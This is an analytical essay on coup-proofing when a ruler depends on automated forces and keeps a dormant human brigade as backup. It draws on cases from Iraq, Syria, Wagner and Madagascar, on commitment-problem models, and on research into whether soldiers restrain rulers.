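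Quinlivan argues that improving officers' skills can restrain them. A skilled officer will count the forces around the capital and conclude that he needs many more units for a coup. He then has to recruit more people, any of whom may give him away. This would deter the commander of a fallback unit only while the machines were working, because once they stopped he would face no other forces.

Quinlivan chose regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often these measures fail. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that the measures give rulers more time but that the risk of a coup over a long reign stays high. Still, none of Quinlivan's three regimes has since fallen to a coup. An American invasion removed Saddam in 2003, rebels removed Hafez al-Assad's son Bashar in 2024, and the al-Saud family still rules.

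### What restrictions cost in battle

Talmadge (2015) argues in *The Dictator's Army* that how well an army fights depends on how it promotes officers, trains, arranges command and shares information. A ruler who promotes officers for loyalty gets commanders who may not know how to fight. If he limits training, his units can't combine tanks, infantry and artillery. Commanders who need his permission to act wait for it while the enemy moves, and if they are forbidden to talk to neighbouring units, they don't know where the enemy is.

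The best evidence for this compares units within one army. In Talmadge's earlier study, most South Vietnamese units worked under such restrictions and fought badly. The country's leaders treated the 1st Division differently. It had essentially the same recruits and equipment as the rest of the army, but in major battles in 1968, 1971 and 1972 it fought about as well as the North Vietnamese. Talmadge concedes that the division did no better than other units in 1975, when South Vietnam collapsed.

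Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) looked for the same effect across many wars. According to Sudduth, they compared the deaths on each side for pairs of attackers and defenders that fought each other between 1965 and 1999. The more an attacker had coup-proofed relative to the defender, the more of its own soldiers died for each defending soldier killed. Sudduth treats this as evidence about counterbalancing, so it may be weak evidence about withheld ammunition or rotation. Talmadge also warns against relying on casualties alone, because an army that runs away may lose few men.

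All this evidence comes from wars between armies. A fallback unit facing a crowd needs far less skill than a division facing tanks, so the same restrictions should do its ruler less harm, unless a neighbour invades while the machines are down. Powell expects coup-proofing to cause the most trouble when a ruler is reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital. A brigade that guards the palace avoids that problem unless the stoppage also leaves a distant province undefended.

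### Saddam Hussein tightens and loosens his grip

Saddam invaded Iran in September 1980 with an army he had shaped to stop coups and put down Kurdish and Shia unrest. He had promoted some lieutenant colonels straight to major general and given them divisions. Popular Army soldiers usually got about two months of training, mostly with small arms. Officers hid failures from him because they feared execution, and senior commanders later said they often got fresher news from the media than from the front.

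Talmadge dates the first loosening to 1982, after Iran had recovered most of its lost territory. Saddam began promoting officers who had fought well, but one of his generals said that even in 1986 many Republican Guard commanders were "brave but professionally unprepared". That year Iran captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq. At meetings in July 1986 and March 1987, the generals persuaded Saddam to loosen control much further, though mainly over the Guard. He recalled many of the political officers, ended the constant rotation and gave commanders more say over operations. The Guard grew from one or two brigades at the start of the war to at least 25. It trained day and night on full-size copies of Iranian positions, and in the first half of 1988 Iraq regained almost everything it had lost since 1982.

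The recovery therefore took at least a year after the main decisions, which Saddam made only after about six years of war. In 1987 one commander was still asking him for three or four months to train troops who were already fighting. A three-day stoppage would be too short for any of this.

Other things changed along with the restrictions. Iran had suffered enormous losses, and Iraq had chemical weapons and some American intelligence. Iraqi units that Saddam kept under tighter control are a useful comparison because they faced the same enemy in the same years. But he had also moved the army's best officers into the Guard, which would have improved the Guard even under the old restrictions. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the improvement to a change in how Saddam saw the threats against him. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general facing a strong enemy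 has less reason to attempt a coup, which suggests that this change was sensible.

Saddam kept worrying about coups. According to Talmadge, he created a Special Republican Guard to protect him in Baghdad while loosening his control of the original Republican Guard, although Quinlivan dates the new force to after the 1991 Gulf War. Talmadge adds that Saddam ousted much of the Republican Guard's top leadership after the war with Iran. But McMahon and Slantchev found that most of the senior commanders they traced kept their posts or were promoted, so the purge may have been narrower than Talmadge's account suggests.

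Other rulers have been slower to relax restrictions on their forces, or have refused. Iran's leaders fought the same war and, in Talmadge's account, never relaxed theirs, even on the Revolutionary Guards they trusted. Stalin at first tightened control, restoring the political commissars' authority over Red Army commanders in July 1941, weeks after Germany invaded. He withdrew it only in October 1942.

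### Syria's eleven days

Rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham began an offensive towards Aleppo on 27 November 2024. They held most of the city within three days and entered Damascus on 8 December, by which time Bashar al-Assad had fled to Russia. Fighting was heavy around Hama, but much of the army abandoned its positions, and many soldiers changed into civilian clothes and went home.

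Coup-proofing alone cannot explain why the Syrian army collapsed in 2024 and not in 2012. The Assads had long kept their best troops and weapons near the capital, and Quinlivan describes how this hurt them in the 1973 war with Israel. Syria gave its new T-62 tanks to units it was holding back, and the divisions that led the attack used older ones. But Bashar's army was organized the same way in 2011, and it held Damascus through the worst years of the civil war.

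Pay, morale and foreign support had all worsened. The Syrian pound had lost more than 99% of its value against the dollar since 2011, and by most accounts an ordinary soldier earned a few tens of dollars a month. Assad ordered a 50% raise for career soldiers on 4 December 2024, four days before his government fell. Many men had served for years in a war that seemed to have stalled without ending. Russian aircraft, Iranian-backed fighters and the Lebanese group Hezbollah had rescued the army in 2015, when it was also close to losing. By late 2024, Russia was busy fighting in Ukraine, Israel had killed much of Hezbollah's leadership, and Iran was pulling its people out.

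The absence of those allies probably mattered most, because the same restricted army had recovered when they came to its aid in 2015. Low pay and exhaustion better explain why so many soldiers would not hold their positions even for a few days. Coup-proofing had probably weakened the army earlier, leaving it dependent on foreigners for its hardest battles. These are judgements about a single collapse in which several causes acted at once, and nobody can say how long a well-paid Syrian army would have lasted without its allies.

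No Syrian officer overthrew Assad, so in one sense his restrictions worked, but they gave nobody a reason to fight for him. Even the guard units around Damascus, which included many members of his own Alawite minority, made no serious attempt to defend the capital. The rebels had promised safety to soldiers who surrendered. Writing about Iraq in 1999, Quinlivan argued that an offer of survival would erode support for a regime more than a threat of destruction would. A ruler who fills his fallback unit with relatives relies on their fear of what would follow his fall. His opponents can try to remove that fear by promising safety, whether or not they keep the promise. In March 2025, forces aligned with Syria's new government killed hundreds of Alawite civilians on the coast.

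### Weapons that need a code

A ruler can open a lock on a unit's weapons in seconds, whereas Saddam could not quickly make up for years of poor training. Nuclear weapons are the obvious model for such locks. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which were on allied aircraft guarded by very few Americans. The locks, known as *permissive action links*, prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right number. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The designers wanted weapons that would always work on a proper order and never without one, and a ruler wants the same from his brigade.

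People who expect an emergency may not tolerate anything that could slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, said the Air Force kept the unlocking codes on its Minuteman missiles set to all zeros for years. The Air Force has disputed this.

A rifle is also much easier to replace or tamper with than a nuclear warhead, and a brigade would have years to find a way around the locks on its rifles. Locks would work better on armoured vehicles, missiles and the doors of ammunition stores than on small arms.

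Suppose the ruler's engineers connect the brigade's ammunition store to the network that runs the machines, so that he can open it from his desk. A faulty update that stops the machines may also disable the lock. The engineers have to choose whether the store stays shut when that happens, like a strongroom in a power cut, or opens, like a fire exit. If it stays shut, the brigade is useless in the failure the ruler kept it for. If it opens, the brigade has all its ammunition just as the machines stop, and an officer planning a coup might get the ammunition whenever he liked by cutting a cable.

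In the earlier comparison, which used invented figures, the unit cut the ruler's yearly risk from 1.0% to 0.66%. Suppose a lock removes the 0.1 percentage points that came from coups while the machines worked, but the unit can neither help nor hurt him if the lock sticks during a machine failure. His risk is then 0.56% if the lock always opens on time and 1.0% if it never does, so he is safer with the lock than with an unlocked unit only if it opens on time in more than about 77% of failures. If the machines already make a coup hopeless while they are working, the lock has no risk to remove, and he is better off without it because it could still stick during a failure.

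The ruler could fit the weapons store with a battery-powered lock that opens when someone types a code at the door. He could then send the code by telephone or messenger even if every computer in the capital was down. But if only he knows the code, a crowd that cuts him off from the barracks also keeps his rescuers from getting their weapons. If he gives a copy to somebody else, that person can arm the brigade against him. In Iraq in June 1973, the Ba'ath Party's security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly succeeded in a coup, which Quinlivan attributes partly to the regime having no other security chief. Splitting the code between two people makes such a plot harder, but the store may then stay shut if either of them is missing.

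Britain accepted the opposite risk for its missile submarines. Their crews can fire without a code from London, because London might have been destroyed by the time the missiles were needed. As a safeguard, several people on board must act together to fire. This is reasonable for a government that trusts its naval officers, but a ruler who locks up his brigade's ammunition does not trust his soldiers that much.

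### Whether a restriction can lift in time

The table's times for rotation and training are based on Iraq's experience. The other times are rough estimates for a brigade that already has fuel and vehicles.

| Restriction | Time needed to lift it |
|---|---|
| Coded lock | Minutes, if the code arrives |
| Political officers | Minutes, by order |
| Ammunition stored elsewhere | Hours |
| Barracks far from the capital | Hours to a day |
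| Split command | Minutes by order, months to work well |
| Frequent rotation | Months |
| Little training | Months to a year |
| Recruitment by kin, or of foreigners | No need to lift it |

A restriction that is quick to lift is not necessarily useful. Once the ruler has issued the ammunition and brought the brigade into the capital, the brigade is as dangerous as if he had never restricted it, and he has no machines to stop it. Locking up ammunition and keeping barracks distant mostly protect him on ordinary days, when the machines already do so. In the example, he still faces a 20% chance that the unit turns on him during a machine failure. To reduce that risk, he needs a restriction that can stay in place while the unit is rescuing him.

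Recruiting relatives or foreigners meets this condition, with the weaknesses already described. Splitting the command might meet it too. The ruler could divide the brigade into three battalions, each with its own palace gate to guard and its own telephone line to him. If each battalion has an independent 20% chance of turning, and any two can beat the third, the chance that at least two turn is about 10%. The ruler in the example would gain from this as long as the unit's chance of saving him, originally 80%, stayed above about 60%. He could also issue ammunition one day at a time, enough to hold a gate against a crowd but not to fight for the whole city.

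The calculation depends on the battalions deciding independently, but their officers probably trained together, draw the same pay and have heard the same rumours about the brigade's future. If all three battalions would turn together or not at all, the danger is still 20%, and the ruler has only made his defence clumsier. Keeping them in different towns and recruiting them from different groups would make their decisions more independent, but they would take longer to reach him and might work badly together.

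## What leverage a unit has if it is needed only when machines fail

Soldiers who could seize the palace during a machine failure might prefer to demand something in return for their help. They have great leverage, but only until the machines are back on patrol, when the ruler can arrest a commander who makes demands. A unit that could decide who governs the country during a three-day failure may therefore have almost no influence for years afterward.

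### What the ruler can offer

Suppose a coup during the failure has a 40% chance of success, and the soldiers value success at 100 and failure at −20. An attempt is then worth 28 to them on average (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 20). The ruler can pay them only 10 at once, perhaps because the banks are down too, so he promises another 50 once the machines are running. If the soldiers think he will keep his promise with probability q, the offer is worth 10 + 50q. They accept only if this is at least 28, so q must be at least 36%.

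The soldiers seem to have little reason to put their chance of being paid as high as 36%. When payment is due, the ruler will have the money and a working army of machines, and only another failure could force him to pay. If the machines have a 2% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one more failure reaches 36% only after about 22 years, when most of the soldiers would have retired.

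Promising more doesn't help the ruler much. Suppose power is worth 100 to him as well, and he keeps all of it if the coup fails. A 40% chance of losing it is an average loss of 40, so he should not be willing to pay more than 40 to prevent the attempt. But his offer adds up to 60. A commander who does this sum will suspect that the ruler doesn't mean to pay, unless the ruler expects to lose his life as well as his office in a coup. He might sincerely promise 20, but the soldiers would have to be 90% sure of getting it.

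If the ruler could pay immediately, any payment between 28 and 40 would leave both sides better off than a coup attempt. But most of the payment has to come after the soldiers have lost their leverage, so the commitment problem arises again.

### Promises made under a rare threat

Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, modeled this problem to explain why some countries became stable democracies while others, such as Argentina, moved in and out of democracy. The model has a rich elite and a poor majority. In each period the economy is either normal or in recession, with a probability of recession, s, below one half. A revolution temporarily destroys part of everyone's income. People have less to lose in a recession, so the poor threaten revolution only then.

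In each period when the elite governs, everyone first sees whether there is a recession. The elite then chooses how much to tax itself for the benefit of the poor and whether to give them the vote. The poor then decide whether to revolt. The elite would lose everything in a revolution, so it will concede whatever is necessary to prevent one.

The elite gives up least by paying the poor. But the poor know the payments will stop once the economy recovers, because nobody can threaten the elite in normal times. They therefore count only what they receive in this recession and what they can expect in later ones. The poor accept if recessions are common, because the later payments add up. If recessions are rare, even the largest payment the elite can make today may be too small. In that case the elite has to extend the vote, which lets the poor set taxes in good years as well as bad.

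A rare threat can therefore win more than a frequent one. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) quotes an example from earlier work by Acemoglu and Robinson. In Germany, unions and socialists threatened unrest almost constantly, so the elite could calm them with promises of future redistribution. In Britain and France the threat came and went, and the elites gave people the vote.

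The model also includes coups, which work the same way with the roles reversed. Under democracy the rich can seize power, but this is worthwhile for them only in a recession. The poor can cut taxes to placate them, but everyone knows taxes will go back up afterwards. If even a tax rate of zero during the recession isn't enough, the rich take power, although the coup wastes income that the two sides could have shared.

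In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich stage a coup because voters cannot make them a permanent concession. An irreversible constitutional limit on taxes could prevent the coup and leave the poor better off too. But Acemoglu and Robinson concede that people can amend constitutions, and that the limit helps only as far as the rich expect it to last. Voting rights were not always permanent either. Argentina, for example, gave all men the vote in 1912 and had a coup in 1930.

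### Why fewer failures can mean more coups

Applying this model to a fallback unit is an analogy, since Acemoglu and Robinson write about voters and taxes. Machine failures take the place of recessions, and the brigade can threaten the ruler only during a failure. Keep the numbers from the example, and suppose that the ruler pays the soldiers 10 during every failure and nothing in between. If they value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today, and the machines fail with probability f each year, accepting this arrangement is worth:

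10 × (1 + 9f)

The 9 is the sum of 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The arrangement is worth at least 28, the value of a coup attempt, only if f is at least 0.2, or one failure every five years.

| How often the machines fail | Value of being paid 10 each time | What the soldiers do in a failure | Yearly chance of a successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 years | 55 | Accept | 0 |
| Every 4 years | 32.5 | Accept | 0 |
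| Every 10 years | 19 | Attempt a coup | 4% |
| Every 50 years | 11.8 | Attempt a coup | 0.8% |
| Every 500 years | 10.2 | Attempt a coup | 0.08% |

If the machines were improved to fail every ten years instead of every four, the ruler's yearly risk of a coup would rise from zero to 4%, because the soldiers would no longer expect enough future payments to make patience worthwhile. Making the machines even more reliable would lower the risk again, because there would be fewer occasions for a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson note the same ambiguity about recessions. When recessions are rare, they threaten a regime less often but make its promises harder to believe. The table covers only coups, and a ruler whose machines failed every two years would also face considerable trouble from crowds and foreign enemies.

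A small but lasting concession would solve the problem. Something worth 2 a year to the brigade for good, starting next year, would be worth 18 today. Together with the 10 in cash, it would match the 28 that a coup attempt is worth, whereas a promise of 50 that the soldiers don't believe falls short. A commander who understood this would ask for less money and more control. He might demand that his own men permanently hold the depot where the machines get their ammunition. If the ruler could not make such a change in three days, or could reverse it later with a software update, the commander would do better to attempt a coup.

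The best test of the prediction comes from Russia. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the *zemstvo*, a local assembly that could levy taxes and pay for schools and health care. The law set the peasants' share of seats in each district, and this share varied widely. Castañeda Dower and colleagues compared these shares with the number of peasant disturbances in each district between 1851 and 1863. Peasants who had rebelled more often received fewer seats, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts, although many theories of political reform imply the opposite. The result held when the comparison used only differences in unrest linked to how common serfdom had been or to how religiously divided a district was.

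That supports the prediction but not necessarily the reason for it. If the elite gave peasants seats because it could not otherwise make believable promises, then the peasants' capacity for unrest should have done more to win them benefits in districts without a zemstvo. Castañeda Dower and colleagues looked at the spread of rural schools and found the opposite. In *A Bit More about Theory in Historical Political Economy*, Gehlbach, who co-wrote the study, calls the result on seats a weak test of the commitment mechanism because something outside the model could have produced the same pattern. For example, officials may have disliked giving seats to peasants who had recently burned down manor houses. The claim that rare leverage leads to demands for permanent change is therefore logically sound, but the evidence for it is rather thin and none of it is about soldiers.

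### What the example leaves out

Soldiers may not know whether the machines have failed. A brigade outside the capital might know only that its telephones are dead. Acemoglu and Robinson assume instead that everyone can see when a crisis has begun. If the machines are still working, a coup will fail and the soldiers will lose 20, so a coup is worth attempting only if the commander thinks it at least 42% likely that the failure is real.

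The ruler could exploit this doubt by occasionally halting the patrols as a drill. If there were two convincing drills for every real failure, the commander would put the chance that a halt was a real failure at one third, and a coup would not be worth attempting. But the ruler can hardly bargain without revealing a real failure. If he suddenly offered 10, the commander would know that the machines were down.

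The unit's leverage depends partly on how long the repair takes. If the prospect of a quick restart cuts a coup's chance of success from 40% to 25%, an attempt is worth exactly 10. The soldiers then have no reason to refuse the cash, even if they believe nothing else the ruler tells them.

A long failure gives plotters more time, but it also gives the ruler time to pay. Suppose he can pay the soldiers 10 a week, and a coup's chance of success stays at 40%. If they expect the machines to be down for about three weeks, he can pay them more than an attempt is worth while they can still make him pay, so neither side has to trust the other. The commitment problem is worst when a failure lasts long enough for a coup but not for many payments.

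A unit's leverage depends partly on whether it can coordinate with rival units. If either of two brigades could hold the palace, the ruler needs to hire only one. Each commander has to worry that the other will settle first, so each will accept less. The two could agree to hold out together, but they would have to do so within days and possibly without working telephones. Acemoglu and Robinson set this difficulty aside by assuming that a person is no worse off for joining a revolution, whether or not it succeeds. That assumption doesn't fit soldiers, who can expect prison or worse if they join a failed coup.

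**Whether the ruler disbands the unit first.** The calculations above assume that the brigade will still exist at the next failure. If it has a 10% chance each year of being disbanded without compensation, the machines must fail about every two and a half years, rather than every five, for payments of 10 to keep it from moving against the ruler. A ruler who reveals that he is considering disbanding the brigade therefore makes his promises less believable and gives its officers a reason to strike before he can act.

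### Wagner's bargain

A bargain with armed men can quickly lose what protects it, as happened with Russia's Wagner Group. Wagner, a private military company led by Yevgeny Prigozhin, had done much of the fighting for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut, which it claimed to have captured in May 2023. In June the Russian defence ministry ordered groups like Wagner to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June his men occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Few forces stood in its way because most of Russia's army was in Ukraine.

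The column turned back that evening after President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus helped arrange a deal under which Prigozhin would move to Belarus and Russian authorities would drop the charges against him. They closed the criminal case within days. On 23 August an aircraft carrying Prigozhin and Wagner's military commander, Dmitry Utkin, crashed north-west of Moscow, killing everyone on board. Western officials suspected an assassination. The Kremlin denied it, and nobody has proved who was responsible.

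If the state did kill Prigozhin, that is what we would expect from the commitment problem. His leverage lasted about a day, and he gave it up for a promise of safety that he could not enforce afterwards. Most of his ordinary fighters fared better. The government did not put them on trial en masse, and many later served in Belarus, Africa or the regular forces. They were still useful, and much less of a threat without their leader.

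Prigozhin was not necessarily naive. No regular army unit openly joined him, so he may have thought his chance of success was far below the 40% in the example. A man who expects to lose a battle for Moscow may accept a promise he only half believes. Prigozhin also said he wanted to remove the heads of the military, not the president. Wagner was not a dormant unit either, since it had spent months at the front.

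### CAPSAT's two interventions

Madagascar's CAPSAT has kept its leverage for much longer. It is an army corps that mainly handles administration and supply, based on the edge of the capital, Antananarivo. In March 2009, after weeks of deadly protests against President Marc Ravalomanana, soldiers at its camp mutinied and refused to help suppress the crowds. Other troops joined them. Ravalomanana gave up power nine days after the mutiny began, and the mayor of the capital, Andry Rajoelina, replaced him.

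The mutiny's leader, Colonel Noël Rakotonandrasana, became defence minister, but he had lost the post by November 2010, well under two years later, and he helped to lead a failed coup attempt against Rajoelina. The corps survived, although Rajoelina later tried to fill it with his own allies and fell out with it.

Protests over electricity and water cuts broke out in late September 2025. CAPSAT again sided with the protesters in October, and Rajoelina fled the country. This time the corps kept power instead of handing it to a civilian. Its colonel, Michael Randrianirina, whom Rajoelina's government had once imprisoned, became president on 17 October. The council he leads has set an election for September 2027.

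The corps first helped a civilian into office and later took the office itself. This fits the idea that soldiers who have seen one bargain weaken over time will want something more lasting next time. But this is only one corps, and there are simpler explanations. The opposition in 2009 had an obvious leader in Rajoelina, while the young protesters of 2025 had none. Randrianirina also had a personal grievance.

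CAPSAT's survival between the two crises matters more for a fallback unit. It handles the army's supplies and salaries, so every ruler needed it in quiet years as well as in crises. A ruler who dissolved it would have had to find someone else to pay his soldiers that month. The brigade in the example does no such work, so a ruler it had chosen could dissolve it before the next machine failure without disrupting anything he used.

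### Commanders who can believe a ruler's promises

Some rulers do make promises that their commanders believe. Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, studied African regimes from 1960 to 2017 and found that those founded by victorious rebels rarely broke down and had fewer coups than other authoritarian regimes. They attribute this to peaceful power sharing between the ruler and his commanders. A rebel leader in a long war has to let commanders run their own operations, or he will lose. By the time they win, the leader and his commanders have relied on one another for years. The rebels also replace the old state's army with their own.

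Meng and Paine support this explanation by showing that rebel regimes more often appoint a defence minister, usually a senior figure from the rebellion. Many other African rulers keep that post for themselves, because a defence minister is well placed to overthrow them.

The shared history may matter less than Meng and Paine suggest. Rebel movements whose leaders cheat one another probably lose more often, so the winners may be movements whose leaders already trusted one another. Commanders also keep their troops after the war, so they don't depend on trust alone. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe came to power after a guerrilla war and ruled for 37 years. In November 2017 he dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, another veteran of the struggle. Just over a week later the army, under a general who had also fought in that war, took control, and Mugabe was soon out of office. The bargain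 between Mugabe and his fellow veterans lasted a long time partly because breaking it was dangerous.

A dormant brigade would have neither advantage. Its officers would spend their careers in barracks while machines did the ruler's fighting, so they would have few chances to learn whether he keeps his word. A ruler who came to power with an army of machines might have no old comrades. The nearest substitute would be a series of machine failures in which the brigade responded, the ruler paid what he had promised, and neither tried to destroy the other. That would require frequent failures, which the ruler would be working hard to eliminate.

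In separate work on power sharing, Paine argues that a ruler might share power with a challenger of intermediate strength. Even then, he may refuse because sharing would reduce his income, although refusing provokes a conflict he could have avoided. The brigade seldom has intermediate strength, because it is nearly helpless while the machines work and nearly irresistible while they don't. The ruler therefore sees either no need to share power with it or great danger in doing so.

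### When a failure could bring lasting concessions

A unit needed only when machines fail has the best prospects if failures are frequent, or if each lasts long enough for the ruler to pay in instalments. It could then expect a steady income, but would have to collect it crisis by crisis. To get a benefit that lasts after the machines are repaired, it needs a concession that the ruler can complete during the failure and can't undo afterwards.

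Few concessions meet that test. A new law or a cabinet seat does not, because a ruler with working machines can ignore the law and arrest the minister. Requiring the machines to receive a code from the brigade each day looks better, but the soldiers would have to trust the ruler's engineers to install this requirement honestly, and the engineers could remove it later. Physical changes are easier for the soldiers to check. The brigade could take away the machines' spare ammunition, or station its own men in the only depot that supplies the machines.

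Holding the depot would give the brigade leverage every week because, like CAPSAT, it would have a job that the ruler cannot do without. In the example, he would agree to this only if he expected to lose less from it than the 40 he expects to lose from a coup attempt. Even then, the concession would last only until he could build another depot, and he would have strong reason to start as soon as the machines were running.

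## Whether that leverage is a check on rulers

A brigade that held the machines' ammunition depot could win a pay rise every year without ever stopping the ruler from jailing a journalist. Its soldiers would have leverage, but only over how he treated them. People who hope that human units will restrain a ruler usually care about how he treats everybody else. Leverage restrains him in that sense if it passes four tests:

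- The ruler takes it into account before he decides what to do.
- It can stop a single order without bringing down the government.
- The people who hold it have some reason to use it for the public.
- The ruler cannot quietly remove it.

### Soldiers who carry out orders every day

Today an order to clear a crowd from a square passes through hundreds of people. A general can ask for the order in writing, a colonel can claim that his vehicles need repairs, and a private can aim over the crowd's heads. They can do this without plotting, and still serve the same ruler the next day. A ruler who expects such resistance will sound out his generals first, and may never give the order.

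In the second half of 2020, the Trump administration wanted to use soldiers inside the United States for purposes from riot control to election security. According to Maurer's *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis*, senior officers firmly resisted because they thought the plans breached the freedoms of assembly and expression they had sworn to defend. Brooks (2025), in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, notes that military personnel still took part in efforts to quell the protests in Washington after George Floyd's death. But the officers' resistance made it harder for the president to use the army as he wished, and the government carried on.

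Refusal achieves less if the ruler can find someone else to carry out the order. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities sent him to prison, and his army went into the city without him. A ruler can also replace likely objectors in advance. In his first two months back in office in 2025, according to Brooks, Trump fired the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who advise commanders on what is legal. That June he sent Marines and National Guard troops to Los Angeles to support immigration raids. Maurer says it is too soon to know what senior officers thought of this. But the dismissals were public, and replacing a few dozen people at the top of an army is much easier than replacing everyone who has to carry out an order.

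Officers who disobey do not always do so on the public's behalf. In 1932 President Hoover had the army clear protesting veterans from central Washington. General Douglas MacArthur then drove them out of their main camp, by most accounts against Hoover's instructions.

Everyday refusal is therefore an unreliable check, but a dormant brigade does worse on almost every test.

| Test | Soldiers who enforce orders daily | Dormant brigade |
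|---|---|---|
| Does the ruler consider it in advance? | Yes, whenever he needs them to act | Only if he worries about the next machine failure |
| Can it stop one order? | Often, by refusal or delay | No, because machines carry the order out |
| Will its holders act for the public? | Sometimes, especially if they know the people in the crowd | Perhaps, but they rarely meet the public |
| Can the ruler quietly remove it? | Not without disrupting daily rule | Yes, because nothing he uses stops working |

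The brigade is weak mostly because it has no order to refuse. If the ruler sends machines to clear a square, the soldiers can only wait until the machines fail, perhaps years later, and then abandon or remove him. That would be a drastic response to an order carried out long before, and for most abuses the ruler would rightly doubt that the brigade would ever respond that way.

### Whether soldiers side with protesters

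*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) provides the best-known evidence that soldiers' refusal matters. It compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which aimed to end a regime, a foreign occupation or rule by another state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counts security forces as defecting only when they failed to carry out orders on a large scale, so it excludes individual desertions.

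Chenoweth and Stephan's analysis found that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success against failure by 46, after allowing for other factors. Defections couldn't have made success 46 times as probable, because about half of the 94 nonviolent campaigns in the analysis succeeded. The estimate is also fragile. Defections occurred in about 52% of the successful campaigns. Ignoring the other factors, a ratio of 46 would mean that they occurred in only about 2% of the failed ones, which is one campaign at most. If three failed campaigns had involved defections instead of one, the ratio would be about 15. Chenoweth and Stephan's later book gives a much lower estimate, that defections raise the probability of success by 60%, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*.

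Stephan and Chenoweth also acknowledge that their data do not show the order of events, so soldiers may have defected because the campaign was already winning. They add that campaigns a government crushed early are seldom recorded, which makes nonviolence look more successful than it is. Critics have since pointed out that many of the campaigns counted as nonviolent included rioting. Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful since about 2010, as Chenoweth has reported.

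Even so, mass refusal by soldiers probably makes a substantial difference to a ruler facing a crowd. It is less clear what makes them refuse. Stephan and Chenoweth found that nonviolent campaigns did not produce significantly more defections than violent ones after controlling for other factors, though they had expected soldiers to side more readily with unarmed protesters, who don't threaten to kill them. The social distance between soldiers and crowd may matter more. In November 1991 Indonesian troops in East Timor, which Indonesia had invaded and annexed, opened fire on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. Few of those soldiers had friends or relatives among the marchers.

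A dormant brigade might be distant from the crowd too, after years in barracks while machines patrolled the streets. The crowd would have had no chance to win over the soldiers until the failure began. Defection in these campaigns usually helped to end a government, so these cases are weak evidence about whether soldiers can stop a single abuse.

Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns had no large-scale defection by the security forces. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials sometimes changed sides instead, as in many of the revolutions of 1989. A ruler who automates his army still faces that danger if he needs clerks, power workers and tax collectors.

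### What soldiers do after removing a ruler

Fear of a coup might improve a ruler's behaviour if soldiers mostly replaced bad rulers with better ones. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues looked at what followed coups against dictators. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups led to democracy within two years. The share rose to 40% for 1990 to 2015, perhaps because foreign donors began to threaten aid cuts unless the plotters held elections. But the most common result in both periods was a new dictatorship, which followed 56% of coups in the first and 50% in the second. The rest replaced the leader but kept the regime.

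New dictatorships that came to power through coups also tended to be more repressive than the ones they replaced. Derpanopoulos and colleagues counted civilians killed by governments or their supporters in the year before and the year after 49 coup attempts since 1990. Deaths fell after only one attempt, although in many cases there had been none the year before.

Thyne and Powell (2016) are more hopeful in *Coup d'état or Coup d'Autocracy?*, finding that coups against authoritarian governments promote democracy, especially in countries otherwise least likely to democratise. They argue that leaders who take power by force need legitimacy and economic growth, and can get both by holding elections quickly. Even a failed coup may help, because it shows the ruler that he must reform to survive.

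The disagreement is largely about what to compare. Military juntas have many coups, and they also hand power to civilians more often than other dictatorships do. A study that mixes juntas with other regimes may therefore attribute to coups elections that the juntas would have held anyway. To avoid this, Derpanopoulos and colleagues compare each dictatorship only with itself, in years with and without a recent coup, and find no statistically significant link between coups and democracy. Their estimates change when they compare all the dictatorships one country has had, as a critic preferred. The narrower comparison seems better for judging the effect of a coup itself, although it leaves few cases of democratisation.

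Later work has not restored the hopeful view. In *Failed Coups, Democratization, and Authoritarian Entrenchment*, Powell re-examined the African cases in which democracy had followed a failed coup, and withdrew much of the claim about failed coups that he had made with Thyne. He found that a failed coup usually pushes a country further in the direction it was already heading, because it exposes the ruler's opponents and gives him a pretext to remove them. A brigade that tried and failed to seize power during a machine failure would give its ruler that pretext. *Clouds with silver linings* (Dahl and Gleditsch, 2023) finds that coups make both democratic and autocratic change more likely, and that the result depends heavily on whether large numbers of people mobilise. Predictive Heuristics' *Good coup, bad coup* (2015) sorted regimes into broad types and found that the most common outcome of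 227 successful coups was no change of type two years later.

Foreign governments can also help soldiers keep power. Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered Egypt $12 billion in aid after its army took power in 2013 (Oxford University Press, 2016). Coup leaders with such backing can more easily ignore demands for elections.

A ruler who fears a coup has a good reason to please his officers, but a much weaker one to treat the public well. Since 1990, about 37% of attempted coups have succeeded, and about 40% of successful coups against dictators have led to democracy. If both rates apply, roughly one attempt in seven succeeds and brings democracy. Soldiers' motives can be mixed, and a fairly typical example is Madagascar's CAPSAT unit, which sided with protesters in 2025 and then kept the presidency for its own colonel.

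### The best case for a dormant unit

The best reason to think that a dormant brigade might restrain a ruler is that he does not know when his machines will fail. If he could predict a failure, he could behave well just before it and badly the rest of the time, but because the machines might fail on any day, he needs the soldiers' goodwill every day.

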